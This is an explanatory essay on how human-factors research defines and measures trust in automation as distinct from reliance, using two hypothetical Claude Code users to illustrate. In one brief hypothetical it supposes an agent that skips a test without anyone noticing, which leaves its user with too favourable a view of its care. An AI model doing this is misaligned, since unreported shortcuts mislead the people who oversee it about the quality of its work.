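# Trust in automated systems: its definition as an attitude, and why reliance in different tests does not rank it

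## What trust and reliance mean in research on automated systems

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It covers the attitude of pilots, plant operators, drivers and, more recently, users of AI systems towards a machine that does part of their work, and how that attitude affects whether they use it. Researchers usually use the word "trust" only for the attitude. They use "reliance" for the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice.

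Suppose two programmers, Ida and Tom, both use Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software on the user's machine. Ida works in manual mode, where the agent stops and asks her before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Tom works in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in his place. Which of them trusts the agent more?

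Tom may trust his agent more than Ida trusts hers, but their use of different modes doesn't establish this. Tom may never have chosen auto mode, since recent versions of the program start in it. Ida may approve every command without reading it. Users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* (2026), a Japanese news report, and in an experiment by Anthropic only 143 of 1,053 paid testers stopped a plainly dangerous command. Tom and Ida may also face different risks. If Ida's agent can reach a company's live customer records and Tom's can reach only a toy project he plans to delete, she has far more to lose from a bad command.

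The same problem appears in data from large numbers of users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. Experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval more often than new users did, and Anthropic took the gradual rise to suggest "a steady accumulation of trust". It also gave another possible cause. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting it to their preferences as they became familiar with it. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. If an unattended session indicates trust and an interruption indicates distrust, then both trust and distrust increase with experience. ITmedia reported that Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026, so users on those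 plans no longer have to change a setting to run a session without approvals, as they did in February.

### The definition and its parts

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" and limits it to situations where that person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods, calls this the classic definition.

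Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which comes between belief and intention. Ida may believe that the agent gets nine edits in ten right. Her trust is the evaluation, partly a matter of feeling, that she forms from beliefs like that one. It may lead her to form an intention to let the agent run, which she then acts on if nothing prevents her. Other definitions use the word "trust" for the willingness to take a risk or for the act itself. Under Lee and See's definition, Ida can trust the agent and still check every step, perhaps because her employer demands it.

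Researchers cannot observe trust directly because it is an attitude. Psychologists call such a quantity a latent construct, meaning that they infer it from what people answer or do. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on explainable AI, describes how researchers usually measure trust. They give users a questionnaire, for example one with 12 items on trust in an automated system, and add up or average the answers to get a number for each user's subjective level of trust. Researchers can observe reliance directly, for example by checking a log file to see whether Tom let the agent run.

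The agent in the definition can be any automation or person that acts on the world on someone's behalf. Researchers can therefore apply findings about trust between people to automation, but the definition leaves open how much of a machine counts as one agent. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes an experiment by Muir and Moray in which a badly performing pump display affected operators' trust in the same pump's control system, which worked well. The distrust did not spread to similar but independent systems. So Tom could well trust the agent to rename variables and distrust it with the network, and a single score for "trust in Claude Code" would combine the two attitudes.

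Trust is also relative to a goal. Lee and See hold that trust is at issue only when a person depends on the agent for something they want. Suppose Ida wants code that an auditor can follow and Tom wants a demo by the evening. The same output may serve Tom's goal but not Ida's, so their attitudes can differ even though the agent behaves identically.

Uncertainty means that the person does not know whether the system will succeed in a given case. Vulnerability is what the person stands to lose if they rely on the system and it fails. Kohn and colleagues treat both as necessary for trust; if either is missing, certainty and control replace it. A programmer who could check the agent's work instantly and undo it without loss would hardly need to trust it. Experimenters therefore have to build some risk into their tasks, and they have done so in quite different ways. Kohn and colleagues mention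 a plant simulation with performance bonuses at stake, a decision aid with a patient's health at risk, and a route planner for a convoy that might come under simulated attack. Refusing the machine's help in such tasks is also risky, because the person may fail without it.

### Why the field separated trust from use

Kelly and colleagues trace the experimental work to Neville Moray's group in Toronto, particularly the doctoral studies of Muir (1987). Muir took a model of trust between people in close relationships, with predictability, dependability and faith as its components, and usefully applied it to operators of industrial machinery. When operators said they trusted a machine, they mainly meant that they expected it to do its job competently.

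Lee and Moray (1992) studied trust with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the task. The plant developed faults, and Lee and Moray tracked how trust and the choice of control changed in response. Their model of that choice has two terms: trust in the automatic controllers, and self-confidence, the operator's belief about how well they would do by hand. This makes it hard to infer trust from use, because two operators may trust the automatic pump equally, yet the one with more confidence in manual control may still switch it off.

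By 2004 the literature contained what Lee and See called "many confusing and seemingly conflicting findings". Researchers had used the word trust to mean a belief, a willingness or an act. Lee and See objected that defining trust as an act risks confusing its effect with the effects of workload, situation awareness and self-confidence, which can also influence whether people use a machine. In their example, operators trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on. If trust meant use, these operators would not trust the machine, and the question of whether trust leads to use would be meaningless.

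Recent work still distinguishes trust from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement in AI-assisted decisions, treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as accepting or rejecting its advice case by case. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI's competence at maths but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Such interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that a person can doubt a system, still rely on it, and give reasons for doing so.

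Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance when they measure them. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments on explanations and trust. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones with help from a machine's predictions. They defined trust as the share of cases in which people relied on the machine, and found that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations did not affect it. In Lee and See's terms, Lai and Tan measured reliance, so the two findings may not conflict. The tasks also differed, which alone could account for the different results. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers may wrongly predict use if they have only questionnaires, or wrongly infer trust if they have only behaviour.

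### Trustworthiness, misuse and disuse

Whether Ida or Tom *should* trust the agent depends on its trustworthiness, which consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, regardless of anyone's attitude toward it. Lee and See sort the information that bears on trust into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why its designers built it). They call trust well calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short of them.

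Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead to a failure to monitor it. They define disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

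Trust and reliance are both used to describe what people did. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* is known to have relied on a broken system. It is plausible to infer that they trusted it, but Parasuraman and Riley also list workload among the factors that affect how people monitor automation. According to Kelly and colleagues, air traffic controllers came to accept and rely on short-term conflict alert, a warning tool, although it had known reliability problems, and the word "trust" appears in none of the reports on the tool in Britain. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust a tool if they understand its limits and see its benefits. The controllers' behavior could also be described as reliance without much trust, and nobody can tell from the record of use alone which description is right.

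### Three claims about measuring trust

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so a 4 indicates more than a 3 but not how much more. People who write that trust cannot be measured directly on such a scale may mean quite different things, and a reader can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

Kelly and colleagues describe trust as an internal state that "cannot be measured directly" and that researchers infer from other observations. This follows almost entirely from defining trust as an attitude, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute the definition, and collecting more ratings would not help. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the same point about conversations with AI models, where the records show what users write next but leave their private beliefs largely unobserved. An indicator can still rank people correctly by their trust, but to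 use it that way, researchers have to establish how it depends on the attitude. Kelly and colleagues allow that one could in theory infer controllers' trust from how often, how fast or how accurately they interact with a tool, provided that the link were beyond doubt.

A different claim is that ratings of trust lack a stable order. If Ida marks 5 on a seven-point item and Tom marks 4, the numbers rank their trust only if a higher mark goes with more trust, for both of them and from one day to the next. That could fail if they understand "somewhat agree" differently, or if trust and distrust can exist side by side, as some researchers cited by Kohn and colleagues suggest, because one number would then have to represent two attitudes. Kohn and colleagues treat rating scales of this type as an ordinal indicator of trust, but warn that a single value may miss its context and its changes over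 time. Lee and See are more optimistic and write that trust "can be measured consistently". The relevant evidence is whether people repeat their answers, whether the items of a questionnaire order people in the same way, and whether the marks change when the machine gets worse.

Finally, the claim may be about behaviour, namely that reliance in unequal tests does not rank trust. Ida kept tight control of the agent near live customer records, while Tom let it work freely on a toy project, and neither faced the other's choice. A questionnaire with excellent statistical properties would not fix that comparison, because their situations differed. Evidence about the same people under different stakes and degrees of uncertainty would help, such as what Ida does with the toy project and what Tom does with the records, together with an argument about which conclusions such choices permit.

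## Whether trust is a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, but there are several competing definitions, and the choice among them affects what counts as evidence. Researchers can tell from a log file that somebody took a risk, but not what they expected to happen.

### Four families of definition

Rotter (1967), whom Lee and See quote, defined trust as an individual's expectancy that "the word, promise or written communication of another can be relied upon". He was writing about trust in people, and he thought of it as a lasting trait, a general expectancy that someone builds up from many experiences and carries into new ones. On that view, Ida might be a trusting person before she ever opens Claude Code.

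Lee and See define trust as an attitude. In their survey of older definitions, they group attitudes with expectations because both concern how likely a good outcome is. In their own model, though, expectations are among the beliefs from which the attitude arises.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". According to Lee and See, this is the most widely used definition. The willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, and must hold whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party.

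Other authors, including Deutsch (1960), define trust by its outcome, saying that a person trusts when their own actions have made them vulnerable or put them at risk. Deutsch studied trust with dilemma games and counted choosing to cooperate as trust. In these games, a player who cooperates gains if the other player also cooperates and loses if the other takes advantage.

The same person can count as trusting a system under some of these definitions and not others. Suppose Ida has to convert a table of customer records to a new format tonight. She has seen the agent do forty such jobs without a mistake and expects it to get this one right. She is still uneasy, because another tool once wiped a table of hers, and she dislikes handing over this kind of work. With the deadline close, she decides to let the agent run unattended. Then she finds that her employer has locked it in manual mode,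 so she reads every command before approving it.

| Trust defined as | Does Ida trust the agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Yes | She expects the job to succeed. |
| Attitude | Hardly | Her feeling about handing over the work is unfavourable, despite her favourable belief. |
| Willingness to be vulnerable | Yes | She is ready to let the agent run, partly because she expects it to succeed. |
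| Chosen exposure to risk | No | She checks each command, so she never takes the risk. |

An interviewer who asked Ida what she expected would record trust, but an analyst who read the agent's log would not. People can also rely on a system they doubt. The student who doubted AI's competence at maths but used it at 2 AM chose to expose themselves to its errors, which is trust by Deutsch's standard. Mayer and colleagues would probably not call it trust, because the student was willing only for lack of an alternative.

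### How beliefs lead to behaviour, and where the chain breaks

Lee and See reconcile the definitions using the theory of reasoned action, a model from social psychology that Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein developed in the 1970s. In this model, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, though each can fail to produce the next.

Ida can form beliefs only from the information that reaches her. If the agent skipped a test last week and nobody noticed, she will believe it is more careful than it is, and her attitude towards it will be too favourable as a result.

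A person can also hold accurate beliefs without the attitude that seems to go with them. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes beginning climbers who have learned that modern ropes do not break in standard use but still cannot stop worrying about them. He noticed something similar in himself after another driver swerved across a country highway and hit his car. His opinion of the average driver's good will had not changed, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

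A favourable attitude may not produce an intention. According to the UNC School of Medicine's summary of the theory, intention depends on both attitudes and subjective norms, roughly what a person thinks others expect of them. Ida may like the agent but have no intention of using it because her team frowns on generated code. Lee and See add that switching on an automated system can take more effort than it saves.

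Obstacles such as the employer's lock on Ida's settings can keep an intention from becoming behaviour. According to ORAU's *Theory of Planned Behavior (TPB)*, the theory was renamed when it added people's confidence that they could perform the behaviour, and a later version added real barriers and skills. The distinction between confidence and real barriers matters because Ida may be wrong about whether she can change a setting.

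It is less certain that attitudes influence behaviour only through intentions, as the original theory claimed. Yi and co-authors tested this in the late 1980s and found that the answer depends on the test's statistical power, how reliably the study measures intentions, and what happens between intention and act. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021) also describes Fazio's MODE model, in which an attitude can come to mind automatically and bias how a person perceives a situation. An operator who leaves an automatic controller running out of habit might never form an intention to do so.

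### Attitude or willingness

Lee and See object that defining trust as an act mixes trust with other causes of use. The same objection applies to defining it as an intention. An operator who lacks confidence in her ability to run a pump by hand will be more willing to leave it on automatic than a confident colleague who thinks equally well of the controller. If trust is willingness, she trusts the controller more than her colleague does, although they differ only in self-confidence.

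Part of this criticism is mistaken. In a later field study of trust at work, Mayer and Davis distinguish willingness from its outcomes, which are the various ways of taking risks with the other party, so their definition does not confuse trust with reliance. The condition about expectations also excludes someone who hands over control out of pure desperation. But the less skilled operator is willing to use the controller both because it works well and because she does the job badly herself, and the definition gives no way of dividing her willingness between the two reasons.

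Someone who defines trust as willingness can reply that willingness predicts action better than an attitude does, because it is one step closer to the act and fewer things can interfere. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* offers some indirect support. It reports that general attitudes toward people or institutions correlate well with patterns of behaviour but not with specific acts, and that predicting a specific act requires measuring the attitude toward that act. This is a good argument for asking a more specific question, but that question can still be about an attitude, so the finding does not require redefining trust as an intention.

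Willingness also predicts reliance partly because it reflects causes other than the attitude. An airline that wants to know whether its pilots will use a new autopilot should probably ask whether they are willing to. A designer who wants to know whether a clearer display has changed what pilots think of the autopilot is better off measuring the attitude, because willingness could rise for reasons unrelated to the display.

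### Trusting a system and favouring its use in a given case

"I trust Claude Code" and "I would be happy to let Claude Code loose on the customer records tonight" express different attitudes. The theory of reasoned action helps to explain how they come apart. It makes an attitude depend on how strongly the person holds each relevant belief and on how good or bad they consider what the belief is about. The usual formula multiplies the two and adds up the products:

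attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

Here b is the strength of a belief and e is its evaluation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ida and Tom both believe with strength 0.9 that the agent will finish the job and with strength 0.1 that it will damage the data. Both rate a finished job at +1. Tom rates damage to his toy project at −1, and Ida rates damage to live customer records at −20. Multiplying each belief's strength by its evaluation and adding the results gives Tom an attitude toward letting the agent run of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and Ida one of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. They would give the same answer if asked how well the agent works, but Tom favours letting it run and Ida opposes it.

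Lee and See's definition can support either reading. The attitude that an agent "will help" is about the system, but they also place that attitude in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and Ida and Tom are in different situations.

Research on technology acceptance usually measures the attitude toward use. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, summarises the Technology Acceptance Model, in which perceived usefulness and ease of use determine a person's attitude toward using a system, and that attitude shapes the intention to use it. In her own survey, more than 450 people read short descriptions of imaginary AI products in pairs, such as a system that recommends restaurants and one that recommends investments. Participants said which they would be more likely to trust for their own purposes, and which they would trust to give its users better output. Inie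 analysed their written reasons but not their choices, so she does not report how often the two answers differed.

How much the wording matters for prediction depends on correspondence, which is how closely the subject of an attitude matches what a behaviour involves. Wicker (1969) had concluded from a review that attitudes probably do not predict behaviour. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, re-examined the research, describing each attitude and behaviour by target, action, context and time. They found strong relations only where at least the target and the action matched closely. An attitude should therefore predict behaviour best when it concerns the same action toward the same target in the same context.

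The statement "I trust Claude Code" specifies only a target, while a log entry might record that a user, Ida, approved a particular command on a particular database one Friday night. If ratings of the statement correlate weakly with such entries, this difference in specificity may be the reason, and trust could still be closely related to reliance. A researcher can ask Ida about approving database commands, or keep the general question and compare her answer with her behaviour over many sessions, since general attitudes do correlate with patterns of behaviour.

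A study reported by Lee and See illustrates the gap between general trust and specific acts. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a complacency scale to measure people's general tendency to trust automation, and observed how well they detected its failures. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers only 18.7%. If general trust led directly to careless monitoring, high scorers should have detected fewer. Poor correspondence between the general scale and the specific task could explain why the scale failed to predict lax monitoring, but not why high scorers did so much better. Lee and See suggest that such people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

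A close match of wording is also not enough for an attitude to predict behaviour. In a review of attitude research, Armitage and a co-author note that attitudes predict behaviour better when they are not mixed, come to mind easily and concern something that matters to the person. Somebody in their first week with a coding agent may have mixed feelings about it and little practice in bringing them to mind.

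Some researchers combine the definitions. Körber, who developed a questionnaire on trust in automation, defines trust as "the attitude of a user to be willing to be vulnerable" to a system's actions, based on the expectation that it will do something that matters to the user (quoted in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)*). Combining attitude, willingness and expectation may be reasonable, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* also allows, as a first approximation, that trust may be a hybrid of attitudes. But the questionnaire's 19 items do not cover all of this definition. "The system works reliably" states a belief and "I trust the system" comes close to an attitude, but no item covers whether the user would let the system act unsupervised. The database's reviewers judged that the final items do not capture the construct as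 Körber defines it.

### Whether people can trust machines at all

All these definitions assume that a person can trust a machine. Many philosophers deny this, and their argument goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them, and defines trust as reliance on another's good will toward oneself. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves may have to keep buying there. They can rely on other people's fear of the security guards, but they no longer trust those people. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

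Baier's examples concern people, but a machine such as a pump controller has no good will, so on her account it can be relied on but not trusted. Scharowski and colleagues report that critics make a similar argument about AI, saying that people can only rely on an object because it does not understand that the user is vulnerable and so cannot intentionally betray the user.

If Baier is right, what questionnaires on trust in automation measure should mostly be called confident reliance, though the order of the scores would not change. Körber's item "The developers take my well-being seriously" is an exception, because it concerns the good will of people, who can have it. A researcher could also ask how users felt after a failure, since Baier treats betrayal as the sign of broken trust. She also holds that trust can be unconscious, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*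 calls uncontroversial. A person could therefore answer a questionnaire honestly and still be wrong about whom they trust.

Most theorists have since dropped the emphasis on good will. Onora O'Neill, as Nguyen recounts, observed that a patient may trust a doctor simply for their professionalism, and Katherine Hawley analyses trust as relying on someone to meet a commitment. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues adapt Hawley's idea to AI and call the commitments contracts. A contract can cover anything useful, such as giving correct answers or protecting private data. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they perceive it as capable of doing so and accept vulnerability to its actions. Trust also requires the person to perceive some risk.

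Jacovi and colleagues answer Baier by saying that people attribute intentions to AI models, so "reliance" describes the relationship badly. They keep that word for machines to which the user attributes no intent. This may explain why someone could feel betrayed by a chatbot but not by a stool. It does not fully resolve Baier's objection, because Jacovi and colleagues also say that AI has no real intent. A follower of Baier could reply that these users are mistaken about what they are dealing with.

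Under the contractual account, researchers should establish the risk before they ask about trust. Jacovi and colleagues apply this to ERASER, a collection of language tasks for testing explanations of AI output. They judge that only two or three of the tasks demand enough effort from people and carry enough risk to involve trust. One of these is reading clinical trial reports to determine a treatment's effect. They argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

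Researchers also have to specify which contract they mean. If Ida trusts the agent more than Tom does to write correct code, but less than he does to keep data private, neither trusts it more overall. Mathematicians call a ranking in which some pairs can't be compared a partial order. Ranking Ida and Tom overall would require weighting the two contracts, and their attitudes don't determine the weights.

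Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to test whether trust is warranted, meaning that it is caused by the model's real capability rather than by something else, such as an attractive interface. The experimenter measures trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures trust again. The amount of change indicates how far the trust was warranted. The procedure therefore requires a measure of trust, and if the ratings are only ordinal, they show the direction of the change but not its size.

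Nguyen challenges Baier more directly and argues that people can trust even objects without minds. On his account, to trust X to do P is "to have an attitude of not questioning that X will P". The person accepts at once that X will do it and tends to deflect doubts about this. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but does not trust it, because they examine it before each step. The same walker trusts firm ground and can think about other things while crossing it.

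Nguyen accepts that feeling betrayed is a sign of trust, and quotes an earthquake survivor who felt betrayed by the ground. He explains that people integrate the things they trust into their own thinking and acting, so when one of these things fails, they feel as if their own memory or hands had failed. A critic may take "betrayed by the ground" as a metaphor, and Nguyen admits that comparing intuitions about language will not settle the matter. He presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, so trust between people can still depend on good will, as Baier holds.

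If trust is an unquestioning attitude, researchers should pay more attention to whether people check a system than to whether they use it. A user in manual mode who approves every command without reading it may well trust the agent, while a user in auto mode who reviews every change does not. Missing checks are still ambiguous, because tired or indifferent users skip them too. Nguyen allows for degrees of trust, because dispositions vary in strength. Researchers could try to rank people by how strong a reason they need before they check, but they would first have to rank the reasons by strength.

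Self-report raises a different problem, since asking users whether they trust the agent may prompt the questioning that their trust had prevented. Nguyen describes a memory researcher who doubts human memory in general, including her own, but still acts without hesitation on what she remembers about breakfast. This suggests that a general question about the agent may do little harm, while a question before every command could make a trusting user suspicious.

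Jacovi and colleagues' account of trust conflicts most clearly with Nguyen's when a user never thinks about failure. Suppose Tom has left auto mode on since he installed the program, and it has never occurred to him that the agent could delete his files. He perceives no risk, so he does not trust the agent by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, but he trusts it completely by Nguyen's, like an experienced climber who gives the rope no thought. If an experimenter warns Tom about what could go wrong, he becomes aware of the risk, as Jacovi and colleagues require, but he may lose the attitude Nguyen describes.

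## How uncertainty and vulnerability change what a test shows

Lee and See limit trust to situations where a person is uncertain and vulnerable. If a researcher runs a test without either condition, participants will still rate their trust and accept or reject the machine's advice, but their ratings and choices will mean something different.

### Why the definition has two conditions

Suppose the agent has converted a copy of Ida's customer table, and she has compared every row with the original. She knows the conversion worked, so she can accept it whether or not she trusts the agent. An experimenter therefore can't learn anything about her trust from her acceptance.

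Now suppose Tom thinks the agent has poor taste but lets it redesign the front page of a toy project that he will delete on Friday. He relies on it completely even though he trusts it very little. Laboratory participants are often in his position. If a wrong answer has no consequences for them, it makes sense to follow even a decision aid they doubt, because doing so saves effort.

In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) consider it redundant to list both uncertainty and vulnerability, because they take vulnerability to include uncertainty about the outcome. Experimenters still have a reason to separate the two. Engineers often define risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity, so a 1% chance of losing €1,000 and a 10% chance of losing €100 count as the same risk. An experimenter who raises the probability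 by making the machine fail more often also gives participants a good reason to trust it less. Raising the severity doesn't change the machine's reliability, so if participants then start checking its work, they are responding to the stakes rather than to anything they have learned about the machine.

Some evidence suggests that the conditions work jointly. *Reconceptualizing Trust* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, reports an exploratory and a confirmatory study in which a three-way interaction of goal importance, reliance and uncertainty best predicted trust. How much each factor mattered depended on the other two. In the dissertation's model, reliance contributes to trust, whereas Lee and See treat reliance mainly as a result of trust.

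### Known and unknown odds

Economists distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, risk and ambiguity. A patient who knows that a treatment works in 30% of cases faces risk, while one who has no idea how often it works faces ambiguity. Vereschak and colleagues count both as uncertainty, but a test with known odds can give different results from one with unknown odds.

*Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (Dechant, Poeller and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 146 people judged whether tweets were offensive, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The screen showed the AI's accuracy, which was 90% in one condition and 60% in the other. At 90%, 18 of 20 suggestions were right. Participants knew the accuracy but still could not tell which two suggestions were wrong.

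Two participants who believe a display of the AI's accuracy expect the AI to be right equally often. If one of them follows it more often, the reason is probably something else, such as how well each thinks they can judge tweets alone. Without the display, they would have to guess how often the AI is right, and the difference between their guesses is a large part of what a researcher wants to know about their trust. Displaying the accuracy therefore removes some of the variation that the test was supposed to detect.

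Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, studied the same distinction in trust between people. Participants' expectations of the other person had a stronger effect on their decision to trust when the experimenters supplied those expectations as objective probabilities, and stronger still when the probabilities were precise. People were also more willing to trust someone than to take a risk on their own. These findings may not carry over to machines, since relying on a pump controller may feel more like a bet than like trusting a colleague. But they suggest that the same people could appear more or less responsive to their expectations depending on how precisely the experimenter states the odds.

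### Actual and imagined stakes

Vereschak and colleagues surveyed how researchers put these conditions into practice. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, for experiments on trust in AI in which the participant made the final decision. A first screening reduced the 5,026 results to 254 papers. The principal investigator read these twice, two weeks apart and in a new random order, to check that the selection was stable. The final 83 papers were published between 2005 and the start of 2021, before today's AI agents. Only 22 defined trust, and ten of those used Lee and See's definition.

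Twelve studies included no element of vulnerability. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real incentives and 48 used virtual ones, so some must have used both. The real incentive was most often money. Eight studies paid a bonus for good performance, and four others combined bonuses with deductions for mistakes. Three made people wait a few seconds after every wrong decision, which soon becomes annoying. With virtual incentives, participants could lose game points, crash a simulated car or cause an imaginary person's death.

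Neither kind of incentive guarantees that anyone feels vulnerable. Participants may ignore a very small bonus, and the pressure of a very large one can harm their motivation. A car crash is far worse than a lost bonus, but participants know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them. Vereschak and colleagues mention a simulated emergency evacuation whose participants rated its credibility 1.5 out of 7. They also cite findings from experimental economics that people may behave more realistically when a virtual environment is immersive enough, and advise researchers to check how immersed participants are.

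People can also react differently to the same stakes. In *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) distinguish perceived risk from a person's propensity to take risks. A €5 deduction may worry one student but not another, and two equally worried students may still differ in how willing they are to gamble.

Vereschak and colleagues say that "confidence" is a more appropriate word than "trust" for studies without vulnerability. In their example, a patient with a mild illness who takes a treatment unlikely to have serious side effects is confident in the doctor's suggestion, while a patient who accepts a treatment despite potentially serious side effects trusts the suggestion. In a shorter paper on the same survey, *On the Way to Improving Experimental Protocols to Evaluate Users’ Trust* (2021), they warn that some experiments may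 have measured confidence, distrust or reliance instead of trust.

This follows from the definition, but the definition alone isn't enough to tell whether people's ratings would change with the stakes. Someone who rates a decision aid 6 out of 7 with nothing at stake might also rate it 6 with a week's pay at stake. If so, the ratings from low-stakes studies would be useful, even though it would be wrong to call them ratings of trust. The behavioural data from those studies would be harder to interpret, because people with nothing to lose may follow advice whatever their level of trust.

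### Experiments that vary the risk

Few experiments vary the risk, and several of these record only ratings or only behaviour. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people planning routes with an automated aid relied on it less when the imaginary driving hazards were greater. Lyons and Stokes (2012) found the opposite in a military navigation task, where people relied more on an automated tool when an imaginary attack was more likely. But the alternative was a human adviser who gave no reasons and, in the high-risk condition, always contradicted the record of past attacks, so it is unsurprising that people preferred the tool. Higher stakes can evidently raise or lower reliance, depending on what alternatives people have.

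Sato and colleagues (2020) used a more personal threat, telling one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. This group felt considerably more at risk than the other, but risk had no overall effect on trust ratings, task performance or attention. It did raise trust ratings slightly under high workload, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that risk changes ratings without changing behaviour.

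In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) tested whether risk changes the connection between trust ratings and behaviour. Eighty-eight participants did a simulated flight task while responding to a warning system that was 90% reliable in one condition and 60% in the other. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly missed problems for others. Half the participants, the high-risk group, were told that poor performance would extend the session without extra pay.

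Research on alarms distinguishes two responses. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, means carrying on when it is silent. The analysis tested whether trust mediates the effect of errors on these responses. Suppose that extra false alarms change a person's trust rating by an amount *a*, and that each point of trust changes compliance by *b* when the rate of false alarms stays the same. The part of the effect that passes through trust is then

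indirect effect = *a* × *b*

If either number is zero, trust does not transmit the effect, even if false alarms change both the ratings and the behaviour.

When Chancey and Handley separated the groups by risk, they found indirect effects of false alarms only in the high-risk group. The effect on compliance passed through participants' trust in the system's purpose, and the effect on reliance through trust in its process. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation with the same design and number of participants, also reports that people gave the more reliable systems higher trust ratings. But the ratings helped to explain participants' behaviour only when the risk was high.

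This is good evidence for keeping vulnerability in the definition, with some reservations. Each risk group had only 44 people, so the link in the low-risk group may have been too weak to detect rather than absent. The experimenters also controlled the errors but not the trust, so something else that changes with errors, such as people's estimates of the system's reliability, could have influenced both the ratings and the responses.

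Wiczorek and Manzey found that how often participants responded to alarms depended on how reliable they thought the alarms were, and that trust did not mediate this relationship. Bustamante (2009) also found that a system's errors affected behaviour without rated trust mediating the effect. Neither experiment varied risk, so both seem to match the low-risk group in Chancey and Handley's study. However, Wiczorek and Manzey's participants earned money according to their performance, so they had something to lose, and trust still did not explain their behaviour. Perhaps the money was too little to matter, or vulnerability is not enough to connect trust with behaviour.

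In *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research*, Hoesterey and Onnasch (2021) describe a virtual-reality task meant to make people feel endangered without harming them. People carry out the task at different heights, and a mistake can lead to a virtual fall. When the researchers checked whether the method worked, they found medium to large effects.

They later used it in an experiment with 65 people who had to repair equipment on another planet. Before walking out on a ramp, participants diagnosed the atmosphere from four readings and chose a protective coating. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp cracked, and anyone who did not turn back quickly fell for a second and a half. One group had an aid that helped gather information, and the other had an aid that recommended a diagnosis, which they could check against the readings. Both aids were always right.

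Trust ratings were no different at high altitude, but the danger of a high fall changed how people behaved. People with the recommending aid checked less than the other group, and this difference was markedly smaller at high altitude. The danger gave participants good reason to be more careful, but not to revise their opinion of the aids, which were equally reliable at every height.

Whether the careful participants still trusted the aid as much depends on the definition of trust. Under Lee and See's definition, they could have. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether someone who monitors another person beyond some threshold of vigilance still trusts them. If not, trust fell with height and the ratings did not reflect the drop. Hoesterey and Onnasch also excluded three people who never checked the aid, although the instructions told them to. Excluding people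 who ignore instructions is sensible, but on Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, those three may have trusted the aid the most.

### A robot in a smoke-filled building

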